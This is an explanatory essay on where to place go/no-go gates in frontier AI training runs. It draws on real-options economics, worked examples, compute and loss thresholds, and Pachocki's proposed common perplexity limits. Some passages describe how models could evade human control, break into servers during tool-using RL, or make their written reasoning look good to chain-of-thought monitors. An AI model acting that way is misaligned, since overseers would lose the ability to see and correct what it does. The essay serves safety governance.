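# Decision gates for AI training runs whose capabilities cannot be predicted

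## Training runs and decision gates

A decision gate is a point where a project may continue only if it meets stated conditions. Manufacturers have used gates since the 1980s to decide which new products to keep funding. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, face a harder version of this problem because they cannot predict exactly what a model will be able to do. A model may develop dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could cause severe harm through misuse or through the model's own actions. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control. The onset of a dangerous capability is the point in training at which it first appears.

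A developer must decide where in a training run to make go/no-go decisions, what to measure at each, and which results should lead it to continue, pause or abandon the run. These choices depend on what the run consists of and how much of it the developer can undo.

### From trial runs to release

A training run is the whole process of producing one model. Before it starts, researchers train many small models with different data or algorithms to work out which ideas are likely to work at full size. The industry often calls these experiments "derisking runs", according to the research group Epoch AI. *Turning compute into intelligence*, an Air Street Press interview with a researcher at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes their purpose as reducing uncertainty before the company commits its compute (computing power) to a big run.

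This preparation costs more than the run itself. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. Only about a tenth of that went into the final runs behind released models; the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. The final runs' share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often. Budgets have grown a great deal since 2024. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's commitment for compute of all kinds in 2026 at about $50 billion, and Epoch's Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter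 of 2026.

A trial run is easy to reverse, although the money spent on it can't be recovered. The developer can delete the small model, which is usually too weak to do much harm if it leaks. The researchers' findings stay useful even if the large run never happens.

Pretraining is the first phase of the run itself. The model processes an enormous body of text, split into tokens (words or parts of words). The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives a higher probability to each token that actually comes next. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes this as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, and argues that most other techniques merely harness the intelligence this process produces.

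The standard measure of progress in this phase is pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting text that developers have held out of training. For a text of N tokens it is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | all the tokens before it)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of this number, so loss and log-perplexity are the same quantity. A model that always gives the right token one chance in four has a perplexity of 4 and, in natural logarithms, a loss of about 1.39. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. An overall forecast of strength does not say which particular abilities will come with it, though,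 and comparisons need care. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. That lowers the loss per token without making the model any better at prediction.

Developers also track effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms and data. If a new method reaches a given loss with 10²⁵ operations and last year's method needed 3 × 10²⁵, the new run has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵ relative to last year's method. The adjustment matters for gates because a fixed limit on raw operations allows more effective compute each time someone finds a better algorithm.

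During pretraining, the developer periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model, and can go back to it later. Engineers do this routinely for reasons unrelated to safety. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-source models, distinguishes a restart, which resumes from the latest checkpoint, from a rollback, which resumes from an earlier one. The deepest rollback in pretraining the largest model discarded 4,217 steps of training. Going back only works if the checkpoint is sound. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) reports that an error corrupted a 120-billion-parameter model's checkpoint from step 3,009, so its developers continued from the one at step 2,909. A rollback restores the weights, but it does not recover the lost machine time or delete any copies of the weights that somebody has made in the meantime.

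In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results, often while using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) describes a standard order in which supervised fine-tuning, which still trains the model to predict the next token, comes between pretraining and RL. The post also explains that pretraining fits the model to a fixed, external collection of text, while in RL the model learns from its own outputs. This difference matters for gates because a developer can inspect the pretraining data before the run begins, but can't do the same for RL data, which the model generates during the run.

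When legislators drafted the European Union's AI Act, RL was a small part of training. According to Epoch AI, pretraining took 90–99% of all training compute, and pretraining compute was a reasonable proxy for capability, which it no longer is. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from RL, so a gate based only on pretraining loss would have missed it.

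RL can also have effects that the developer cannot undo. A model in pretraining only predicts text, but a model in RL with tools runs code and sends requests over networks. If it breaks into somebody else's server, rolling back its weights does not undo the intrusion. The same risk arises when staff use a new model for coding and research before its public release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) names frontier RL runs and internal deployments as the workloads the company had considered riskiest, because they can combine advanced capabilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. Monitoring is a further expense, which the company estimates adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the computation spent on running a model) being monitored.

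Release exposes the model to everyone. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, it can restrict or withdraw access later, though it cannot undo what users have already done. If it publishes the weights, it cannot recall them. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) recommends gradual release for this reason, increasing exposure as evidence of safety accumulates.

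In every phase, the developer learns about the model's abilities largely from evaluations, which are structured tests of a model's properties. Shevlane and colleagues divide evaluations for extreme risks into tests of whether a model could do serious harm and tests of whether it is inclined to. A test point is a planned time to run evaluations. It is a decision gate only if the training run cannot continue without an acceptable result.

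### The parts of a gate

The most widely used account of gates comes from Robert Cooper, a Canadian business professor who developed the stage-gate process in the 1980s. Cooper's *The Evolution of StageGate* traces the process to an interview at General Electric's laboratories in Schenectady, where a senior manager told him that developing a product is nothing more than gathering information to fill gaps in knowledge. Cooper says more than half of companies worldwide now use the process for new physical products.

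A project in this scheme alternates between stages and gates. In a stage, the team tries to answer particular questions, for example by studying likely buyers or testing the product in a laboratory. It analyses the results and writes short reports, called deliverables. At the gate, managers compare the deliverables with criteria agreed beforehand. In an example from KTN's *Stage-Gate*, a guide for innovators, the deliverable is a forecast of market growth and the criterion is growth of at least 6% a year. Stage-Gate, the company that promotes the process, calls these managers gatekeepers and describes them in its overview of the model as senior leaders who both judge projects and allocate resources. Mind Tools, a publisher of management training, warns against letting the gate meeting become a mere project review.

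Gatekeepers can make four decisions, and each has a counterpart in a training run. "Go" releases the money and people for the next stage. "Hold" pauses the project, so the developer saves the weights and uses the chips for other work. Shevlane and colleagues advise developers to prepare for a hold by keeping useful projects ready for idle machines and by not promising customers a model on a fixed date. "Rework", which Cooper's followers call "recycle", sends the team back to repeat the previous stage. For a model, that could mean returning to an earlier checkpoint and changing the data or the training tasks. Shevlane and colleagues add that the change should remove the underlying fault rather than just improve the test score. "Abandon", originally called "kill", ends the project, though the developer may still train a smaller or weaker model instead.

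Cooper calls his process an investment model and says that managers at a gate are "buying options on the project". A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to take a later step in a real project, such as delaying, expanding or abandoning it. For example, a family holds a real option if it pays a small deposit to keep a house off the market until its surveyor has reported. It can then buy the house, or walk away and lose only the deposit. Each stage of a project works like this deposit, and economists have worked out in some detail how to calculate how much it is worth paying.

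### What a training run does to the scheme

Cooper defines risk as uncertainty multiplied by the amount of money at stake. In his process, a company limits risk by spending little while uncertainty is high and more once the team has answered its questions. This works if a project's faults appear before the expensive stage. A drawing or prototype can reveal that a machine will not sell or will not run, usually without hurting anybody.

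Neither condition reliably holds for a frontier model. The trial runs are cheap, but a small model may lack the ability that makes the large one dangerous, so testing it may reveal nothing about that danger. In research on real options, "technical uncertainty" means uncertainty that can be resolved only by continuing the project. Uncertainty about an untrained model's abilities is largely of this kind, so the developer has to pay for the expensive stage to learn whether it should have started it.

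A gate in the middle of the run doesn't fully solve this either, because a dangerous capability may emerge between two gates. Suppose a run of 100,000 steps has a gate every 10,000, and the capability emerges just after step 41,000. The model passes the gate at 40,000 because it doesn't yet have the capability, then has it for nearly 9,000 steps before the next test. In pretraining, the main danger during that gap is theft of the weights, and a developer that discovers the capability at step 50,000 can still delete them. In RL with tools, the model may be using the capability throughout the gap. An interval between gates that is tolerable in pretraining may therefore be reckless in RL with tools, which is a good reason to place a gate before a model first receives tools, regardless of what happens elsewhere in the run.

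The company Stage-Gate lists six gate criteria, including market attractiveness, technical feasibility and financial reward against risk. None concerns harm done during the work. A developer can write its own criteria, but it has to specify the fault each one is meant to detect. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once log-perplexity falls to about 0.68–0.7, but he does not know what they will be and allows that nobody may be testing for them yet.

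### Four views of how gates should work

One response is to set limits before a run begins. Pachocki proposes that developers commit not to cross shared limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, but observe that it does not specify an adjudicator, the role Cooper calls a gatekeeper.

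Others would test at set intervals during the run, as Shevlane and colleagues recommend, and delay or pause it if the results are sufficiently concerning. A more permissive approach is to continue the run under monitoring and stop it if warning signs appear. The main example is OpenAI's two-week pause in RL training in the summer of 2026, which followed a security incident and early evidence of dangerous hacking ability in a coming model. The strictest approach is to keep the run stopped until the developer has produced a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is acceptably safe.

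Much of the disagreement is about facts. The views differ on whether dangerous capabilities arrive without warning and whether tests reveal what a model can do. If developers can predict these capabilities from loss or the behaviour of smaller models, they can set a limit in the right place beforehand; otherwise, even frequent tests may come too late. A model may also be capable of more than its testers elicit, and both interval testing and waiting for warning signs depend heavily on what testers find.

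A hold is worthwhile if the developer learns something during it, but some of the lessons may be available only from a more capable model, and rivals may keep training in the meantime. It is also uncertain whether an organisation that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a run will stop when its own gate requires it. Researchers who study failed projects use the term "escalation of commitment" for continuing because of what one has already spent, despite the evidence.

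## The value of waiting, continuing and abandoning

A developer that has a plan and enough chips can start a training run today, start it next year, or start it today and stop partway. The usual test of an investment, net present value, ignores the options to wait or stop. It subtracts expected costs from expected benefits, discounting both for the time until they arrive, and approves any project if the result is positive. That rule is right for a firm that must decide now or never and then stick to its decision. From the 1970s onward, economists worked out what a firm should do if it can wait or stop. Some of their results support holding back and others support starting early, so a developer needs to know which ones apply to a training run.

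### Choices that cannot be undone

The earliest results concern forests and wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the development of natural areas whose future value is unknown. Henry (1974) studied a ring road that would cut through the public forests around Paris. In both cases, a planner can build later after choosing to wait, but cannot restore the land after building.

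Both papers found that a planner who replaces each uncertain quantity with its average will build too often. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the reasoning with two periods. Let D be the value of developed land in the second period and P the value of preserved land. The planner learns both at the start of that period. If the land is still untouched, the planner can then choose whichever is larger, so the prospect is worth E[max(D, P)], where E stands for the average over everything that might happen. A planner who ignores the coming information values the same prospect at only max(E[D], E[P]). The difference is the quasi-option value:

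QOV = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

Quasi-option value is never negative. Suppose developed land will be worth 10 next year and preserved land will be worth either 0 or 16, with equal chances. Preserved land is worth 8 on average, so a planner who looks only at averages would build. Waiting for the answer lets the planner build if preserved land turns out to be worth 0 and preserve it if it turns out to be worth 16, which is worth 13 on average. The quasi-option value is the difference between 13 and 10, so building this year makes sense only if it earns at least 3 more this year than preservation does.

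The argument holds even if the planner doesn't dislike risk, but only if information arrives during the delay. If the planner will know no more next year than now, the 13 falls back to 10 and the case for waiting disappears. In its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

The result is most secure for all-or-nothing choices. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) explains that economists have disputed it when the planner chooses how much to build. For example, a firm that buys machines before it knows the price of its product, and hires workers afterwards, may buy more machines when it expects to learn more. The paper argues that many such cases fit the rule if flexibility is defined properly, and that true exceptions are unusual.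 The original result covers a go/no-go gate, which is an all-or-nothing choice, but it is less certain to hold for the choice of how large a run to plan.

Publishing a model's weights, which the developer cannot recall, is the closest thing in AI to building the road.

### How long to wait

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, finds the same effect in ordinary business. A firm can build a factory for $800 that will make one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the factory is worth $1,100 on average, so building now has an expected gain of $300. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, its expected gain in today's money is $386. The firm should wait, even though building now passes the usual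 test of a positive expected gain.

That $86 improvement combines a loss from the delay with a gain from the information. If the firm waited a year and then built regardless of the price, its expected gain would fall from $300 to $273, a loss of $27. Knowing the price before deciding adds $114. A hold is worthwhile whenever the gain from the information exceeds the loss from the delay, so a developer considering one has to estimate both.

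Dixit and Pindyck's textbook *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) made this approach standard. It treats the full $86 as the value of the option to postpone. Fisher argues that this is the same quantity as quasi-option value, but the two are equal only if a planner who ignored the coming information would have waited anyway. In the widget example, that planner would build at once. The quasi-option value is $114, and the option to postpone is worth less because the firm gives up something by waiting.

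In practice, uncertainty rarely clears up in a single year. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982; final version 1986) models the value of the finished project, V, as changing randomly at every instant, forever, following a geometric Brownian motion. The firm can pay a fixed cost I at any time to receive the project, and it wants to know how high V should be before it pays.

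The answer depends on three rates. The interest rate is r. The payout rate, δ, is what the finished project would earn each year as a share of its value, and therefore what the firm gives up by waiting. Volatility, σ, is the standard deviation of the yearly percentage changes in V. Pindyck shows that the option to invest is worth aV^b, where a is a constant and b is the positive solution of

½σ²b(b − 1) + (r − δ)b − r = 0

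which is

b = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}

Two conditions then determine the threshold V*. When the firm invests, the option it gives up must be worth exactly what it gets in return, so a(V*)^b = V* − I. The two sides must also have the same slope at that point, because otherwise the firm could do better by investing slightly earlier or later. Combining the conditions gives

V* = I × b/(b − 1)

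With r and δ both at 4% and σ at 20%, the equation for b reduces to b(b − 1) = 2. This gives b = 2 and V* = 2I, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. Investing today in a project that costs 100 and is worth 150 would gain the firm 50, but the option to invest is worth about 56. If volatility rises to 30%, the threshold rises to about 2.8 times the cost. If the payout rate doubles to 8%, the threshold falls to about 1.4 times the cost, because the firm forgoes more by waiting. For an AI developer, the payout rate would include the revenue that the finished model would have earned and, if rivals keep training, the loss of competitive position.

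The factor of two should not carry over to a training run, because Pindyck's main derivation assumes that some traded asset moves in step with the project's value, and no asset tracks the danger of an untrained model. The assumption may also fail for a new product unlike any existing one. In that case the firm can still calculate a threshold, but the theory no longer supplies the right discount rate. The direction of each effect does carry over. More uncertainty about a commitment raises the standard it should meet, and greater losses from delay lower it.

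The same reasoning applies to stopping. McDonald and Siegel note that their formula also covers when to scrap a project, and there too the firm should wait until scrapping is better than break-even by some margin. Pindyck describes a model of copper mines in which owners sensibly keep a mine open at a loss, since the price may recover and a closed mine floods or caves in. They also keep a closed mine shut for a while after prices recover, because reopening it is expensive. Both delays shrink as stopping and restarting get cheaper. A developer can resume a run from a saved checkpoint, so holding it mainly means idle machines and lost time. That is a reason to hold a run on weaker evidence than would justify closing a mine.

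### When it pays to start

Waiting helps only if the information will arrive by itself. Pindyck changes the widget example so that the factory costs $1,200 and the firm must build it this year or never. Building the factory now loses $100 on average. If a $50 market study would reveal next year's price, the firm should buy the study, because half the time it will go on to build a factory worth $1,600. Buying the study and then deciding whether to build gains $150 on average, although the factory alone fails the usual test.

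Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, extend this to research with many stages. The firm pays for each stage as it goes and learns something from it about the final benefit. It receives that benefit only if it completes every stage, and it may stop at any time. Let C be the expected cost of the stages that remain, μ the firm's current estimate of the benefit, and s the standard deviation of that estimate. If s shrinks in proportion to C as the work proceeds, the firm should continue as long as

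C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ]

where Y follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. The right-hand side is the average of those values of Y that are at least μ. If C and s are both 100, the firm should carry on with an expected benefit as low as about 30. If s is above about 125, it should carry on even when the expected benefit is zero. Bad news will cost it only the stages it has paid for, while good news may lead to a large gain.

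The value of being able to abandon a project depends on how early information arrives. Wind-tunnel tests on small models of an aircraft remove a lot of uncertainty for little money, so a firm can reasonably start such a project even when its prospects are poor. For projects that stay uncertain until late, Roberts and Weitzman conclude that the right to stop adds almost no value far from the end, so the firm should start only if the expected benefit roughly covers the whole expected cost. Near the end, the firm should almost always finish and look at the result, because it has little left to spend and much is still uncertain.

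A training run is a late-resolving project if small trial models reveal little about the dangers of the full-sized one. In that case, the developer should take seriously the advice about starting but distrust the advice about finishing. Finishing to see what happens makes sense in this investment model because the firm can reject a bad result at no further cost.

In *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, Pindyck (1992) explains why uncertainty sometimes favours starting a project and sometimes favours waiting. Technical uncertainty, which a firm can resolve only by carrying on with the project, favours starting. Suppose the first phase of a project costs $1, and there is an even chance that a second phase, costing $4, is needed to finish it. The finished project is worth $2.80. The expected cost of finishing is $3, which is more than the project is worth, so the usual test rejects it. But a firm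 that plans to abandon the project if it needs the second phase can expect to gain $0.40 by starting.

Uncertainty favours waiting when it will resolve outside the project, because the firm's own work can't resolve it. Suppose a project is worth $3.20 and costs $3 today, but next year will cost either $2 or $4 with equal probability. Starting now gains $0.20. Waiting, and building only if the cost falls, gains $0.60 on average.

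Outside uncertainty usually has the larger effect. In one of Pindyck's calculations, a finished asset is worth 10, the firm can spend at most 2 a year on it, and interest is 5%. If the cost is certain, the firm should start when it is below 8.9. Technical uncertainty so large that the standard deviation of the total cost equals its expected value raises the limit on expected cost to 13.8. Outside uncertainty of 20% a year lowers it to 4.9. With both, the limit is 7.6, so the firm should be more cautious than if the cost were certain.

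Pindyck applied the model to the American nuclear power plants of 1982, when utilities expected to pay an average of $1,435 per kilowatt for capacity worth about $2,000. If engineering surprises had been the only uncertainty, building would have been worthwhile up to a limit of between $1,609 and $1,881 per kilowatt. But costs also changed for outside reasons, chiefly unpredictable regulation, which lowered the limit to between $871 and $1,293. The average plant was above this limit and so not worth continuing, which seems to justify the utilities that cancelled theirs.

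A training run involves both technical uncertainty about the model's abilities and external uncertainty about chip prices, new laws and other people's research on monitoring. The external factors will change whether or not the run goes ahead, so a developer that expects important news about them has a reason to wait. If its only open question is what the model can do, waiting will not answer it.

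### A run in three stages

A small example shows what the right to abandon a run is worth. A developer plans a run whose three stages cost 10, 30 and 60, say in millions of dollars. A safe model is worth 200. With probability 0.2 the model is dangerous, in which case finishing it earns nothing and causes a loss of 400. The example ignores interest.

If the developer commits to the whole run at the start, it can expect

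0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 400 − 100 = −20

and it should not begin.

Now suppose a perfect test is available after the second stage, and the developer will abandon the run if the model fails. The developer always pays for the first two stages, which cost 40. It pays the last 60 only for a safe model:

0.8 × (200 − 60) − 40 = 72

Together, the test and the right to abandon turn a run that the developer should refuse into a very good one. Neither has any value alone, because a test saves nothing if it cannot change the decision, and a developer that reaches the gate without a test should finish the run anyway. By then the 40 is already spent, and the last stage is worth 160 − 80 − 60 = 20. A run that was not worth starting can therefore be worth finishing, even with no new evidence. The theory assumes that the developer will actually abandon a model that fails, but research on failed projects gives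 reason to doubt this.

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose this one catches 70% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and the developer abandons every model it flags. A safe model reaches the last stage with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and a dangerous one with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The value of the run is

0.72 × (200 − 60) − 0.06 × (400 + 60) − 40 = 33.2

Missed dangers account for 27.6 of the fall from 72, and false alarms for the other 11.2.

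These figures count the whole loss of 400, whoever suffers it. A developer that ignored harm to other people and expected to bear none of the loss itself would value the full commitment at 60 instead of −20. The imperfect test would then reduce the value of the run to 57.2, because this developer would lose more from false alarms than it saved from true ones. After a warning, it would do better by its own accounts to finish the model anyway, so the gate's effectiveness depends on how much of the harm the developer counts.

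The example also bears on where to put the gate. If the developer could run an equally accurate test after the first stage, the value would rise modestly, from 33.2 to 39.8, because the developer would no longer spend 30 on models it was going to abandon. But if the model develops further in the second stage and the later test therefore catches 78% of dangerous models instead of 70%, the later gate is better, because a gate here mainly protects the 400 and the money already spent matters much less.

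Finally, suppose that in half of the dangerous models the capability has its onset after the test. The test still catches 70% of those that are already dangerous, but it can't detect an ability that does not exist yet. It therefore catches only 35% of dangerous models overall. The probability of finishing a dangerous model rises from 0.06 to 0.13, and the value of the run becomes

0.72 × 140 − 0.13 × 460 − 40 = 1.0

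Almost the entire benefit of the gate has gone, although the test is as accurate as before on the model in front of it. (The calculation assumes that the test never flags a late-developing model by accident. If it flagged 10% of them, as it does with safe models, the value would be 5.6.)

Both kinds of failure reduce q, the share of dangerous models that the developer stops in time. If false alarms stay at 10%, the run is worth 92q − 31.2, so it is worth starting only if q is above about 34%. A developer can raise q by improving the test or running it later, but no improvement will make up for running it too soon.

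### Trouble that arrives all at once

This problem is easy to miss in standard option models because they represent a project's value as changing continuously. Under geometric Brownian motion, the value can fall a long way, but it passes through every value in between, so a firm that has decided to abandon a project at 50 can do so at 50. The right to abandon therefore limits the loss almost perfectly, as if q were always 1, and a firm can justify starting quite risky projects.

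Roberts and Weitzman's main result assumes that a small amount of information changes the firm's beliefs only a little. They note that some research instead brings sudden breakthroughs or setbacks, suggest calling such projects "Eureka", and leave them for others to analyse. A capability that is absent at one test and fully present soon afterwards is a sudden change of this kind. The developer's estimate of the danger might jump from 2% to 90%, skipping the 10% at which it had planned to stop.

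McDonald and Siegel do allow for one kind of jump. In a version of their model, the project's value can drop to zero at any moment, for instance because a competitor brings out something better. They show that the firm should add the yearly probability of this drop to its discount rate. With the interest rate at 4%, volatility at 20% and no expected growth in value, a 4% yearly chance of a drop lowers the threshold for investing from 2 times the cost to about 1.64 times, because the opportunity may vanish while the firm waits.

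This is not a reason to hurry a dangerous training run. In that model, the jump destroys an opportunity that the firm has not yet paid for, so the opportunity's value can fall no lower than zero. A dangerous capability appears in a run that is already under way, and the loss may be far larger than the sum invested. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) makes a similar criticism of option models of technology races, which cap a firm's loss at its sunk cost, the money it has spent and can't recover, even though an AI catastrophe would fall on everyone. In the three-stage example, a developer that thought it could lose at most its 100 would leave out the largest possible loss.

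The option to abandon a run can still have value when capabilities change suddenly, but how much depends on the time between a dangerous capability appearing and causing harm. If the capability appears without warning but causes no harm until the developer finishes or releases the model, a test at the end of the run would still catch it in time, and the developer would lose only the money it had spent on the run. If the harm comes before the next test, the developer cannot abandon the run in time to prevent it.

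### When harm comes before the gate

So far the example has assumed that only a finished model can do damage. This is roughly true of pretraining but not of RL with tools. Suppose instead that a quarter of the dangerous models cause their loss of 400 during the second stage, before the test. Abandoning the run after the test would then be too late to prevent that loss.

The value of the run now falls from 72 to 52 even with a perfect test after the second stage. With the imperfect test, it falls from 33.2 to 20.1, assuming that the developer abandons the run as soon as it sees the damage. If, in addition, half of the dangerous models develop their capability after the test, the value is −12.1 and the developer should not start the run.

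The early stages have in effect become more expensive. The second stage costs 30 in computing and staff, plus an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.25 × 400 = 20. This weakens the argument that technical uncertainty favours starting, which assumes that the developer spends only money to learn from the early stages. When those stages can themselves do irreversible harm, the developer is in the position of Henry's road planner, and any information it could get by waiting becomes valuable again.

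It also changes where the gate should go. Previously, a later test that caught 78% of dangerous models was better than an earlier one that caught 70%. Now the run is worth 40.7 with the 70% test after the first stage, and 40.8 with a test after the second stage that raises as many false alarms but catches every dangerous model still in training. Perfect detection at the second stage barely makes up for the harm done before the test.

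The early test can achieve this only if the capability is already present when the developer runs it. If the capability appears during the second stage, the developer has to limit what the model can reach while that stage runs, for example by cutting it off from outside networks. In this example, completely effective containment would be worth up to 20 if a perfect test followed it, and about 13 if the imperfect one did.

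## Setting limits before a run begins

A developer loses least by refusing a training run before it starts. At that point the developer has not spent the money, there are no weights to steal, and no model has used a tool. A later gate is not always enough. In one version of the three-stage example, the run had a negative value even with a gate after the second stage, so the only good decision was not to begin. Adopting a limit in advance makes that decision a rule, which managers agree to before they have a half-finished model to protect.

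A limit set before a run begins needs a quantity that the developer can forecast and that tracks the danger. Developers can forecast pretraining loss better than almost anything else they measure. Most of the argument is about whether it tracks the danger.

### Forecasting loss from small runs

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, and colleagues showed that a language model's loss falls along a smooth curve as its developers add compute, data and parameters (another name for weights). Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Researchers call the curves scaling laws, and a common form is

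L(C) = c + a × C^(−b)

where L is the final loss, C is the training compute, and a, b and c are constants that the developer estimates from small runs. The constant c is the floor, the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

Suppose runs of 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ operations end with losses of 1.40, 1.20 and 1.10. The first tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.20 and the second by 0.10. If the gains keep halving, those still to come add up to another 0.10, which puts the floor at 1.00, and a run of 10²⁵ operations should end at 1.025. A developer that has promised not to go below 1.04 can work out that its largest permitted run is about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. (Real curves flatten much more slowly than this one.)

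OpenAI used this method for GPT-4. Its technical report of March 2023 describes a curve fitted to models trained with the same methods and at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The researchers made their forecast shortly after the run began, without using its partial results. The forecast closely matched GPT-4's final loss on some of OpenAI's own code that they had kept out of training.

The forecast assumes that the training method works as well in a large run as in a small one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new algorithms help little or even do harm in small runs, but help more as compute grows. In an invented example, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A developer that relied on its small runs would expect a weaker model than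 it got.

It can guard against this by leaving a safety margin between the level at which it acts and the level it thinks dangerous. It can also check the loss at every checkpoint, which takes almost no extra computation, and stop if the run is about to cross the limit. But developers usually shrink the adjustments to the weights towards the end of a run, which makes the loss drop quickly, so an unfinished model can be closer to the limit than it looks.

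### Limits on training compute

Lawmakers have chosen a simpler quantity, training compute. A developer knows a run's pretraining compute almost exactly before it starts, because for a standard model it is about 6 × parameters × tokens. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and counts later fine-tuning and RL as well as pretraining. Both laws impose duties on developers above the threshold without forbidding the run, but a developer could adopt a compute threshold as a hard limit.

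A fixed limit on training compute allows better models every year, because the same amount of compute produces a better model. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined the published training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public data sets of each year, and scored the resulting small models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data increased effective compute 12-fold and better methods increased it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, a fixed limit on operations allowed about 44 times as much effective compute in 2025 as in 2019. The runs used at most 10¹⁹ operations, so the increase may be quite different for frontier models.

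Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took under 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A limit at that level would not have stopped those models. Public estimates of their compute were typically too high, so outsiders would have had trouble checking compliance. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, but that supports limiting a laboratory's total compute more than limiting a single run.

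Compute limits have a second weakness if they cover only pretraining. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) points out that companies have been turning to other methods, such as having a model reason at length before it answers.

A loss limit deals with the first weakness. If a new algorithm made training three times as efficient in the example above, a limit of 2 × 10²⁴ operations would let the developer train a model that would previously have needed 6 × 10²⁴. A loss limit of 1.04 would instead reduce the largest permitted run to about 7 × 10²³ operations, and the model would be no stronger than before.

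### Pachocki's common limits

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its own models for the first time, measured on a sample of its internal source code. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German account of the essay. Pachocki associates GPT-3.5's loss with fluent conversation and GPT-4's with useful step-by-step reasoning. Models below 0.8 brought large advances in hacking and mathematics. When OpenAI's staff moved to a model at about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single internal chat thread.

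Pachocki reasons that if new abilities arrived at each earlier step, more should arrive in the window from about 0.68 to 0.70. He thinks AI research could see a burst of results like the one in mathematics as early as 2027. He prefers loss to benchmarks because models soon get near-perfect scores on any set of tasks, whereas loss has remained the same measure for years.

He proposes that by the time developers first use models in that window, they should have shared standards for evaluating them, disclosing information about them and attacking one another's safety cases to find flaws. They should also commit to common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross the first until the ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. Each later limit would have its own milestone.

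Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, OpenAI's main method for checking what its models are doing. It involves reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. In an earlier essay, *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) gave three reasons why this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, which developers have to supervise, and this gives models an incentive to make the reasoning look good. Models are also getting better at controlling their own reasoning, and better pretraining makes them much more capable without any written reasoning.

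The last reason is the best argument for limiting pretraining in particular. A model that becomes more capable through pretraining can do more without writing out its reasoning, so monitors see less of how it works. If it instead improves by reasoning for longer in writing, monitors can read what it wrote. A loss limit therefore restricts the kind of progress that most weakens this form of oversight.

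The proposal is unfinished as a decision gate. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki does not say where the first limit should lie or when it should take effect. On the day the proposal was published, OpenAI staff told critics that it was not yet specific. "A successor to chain-of-thought monitors" is also too vague for a gate criterion, since a laboratory keen to proceed could call almost any new monitoring tool a successor. The criterion would have to specify which behaviour the new tool must detect and how often it may fail.

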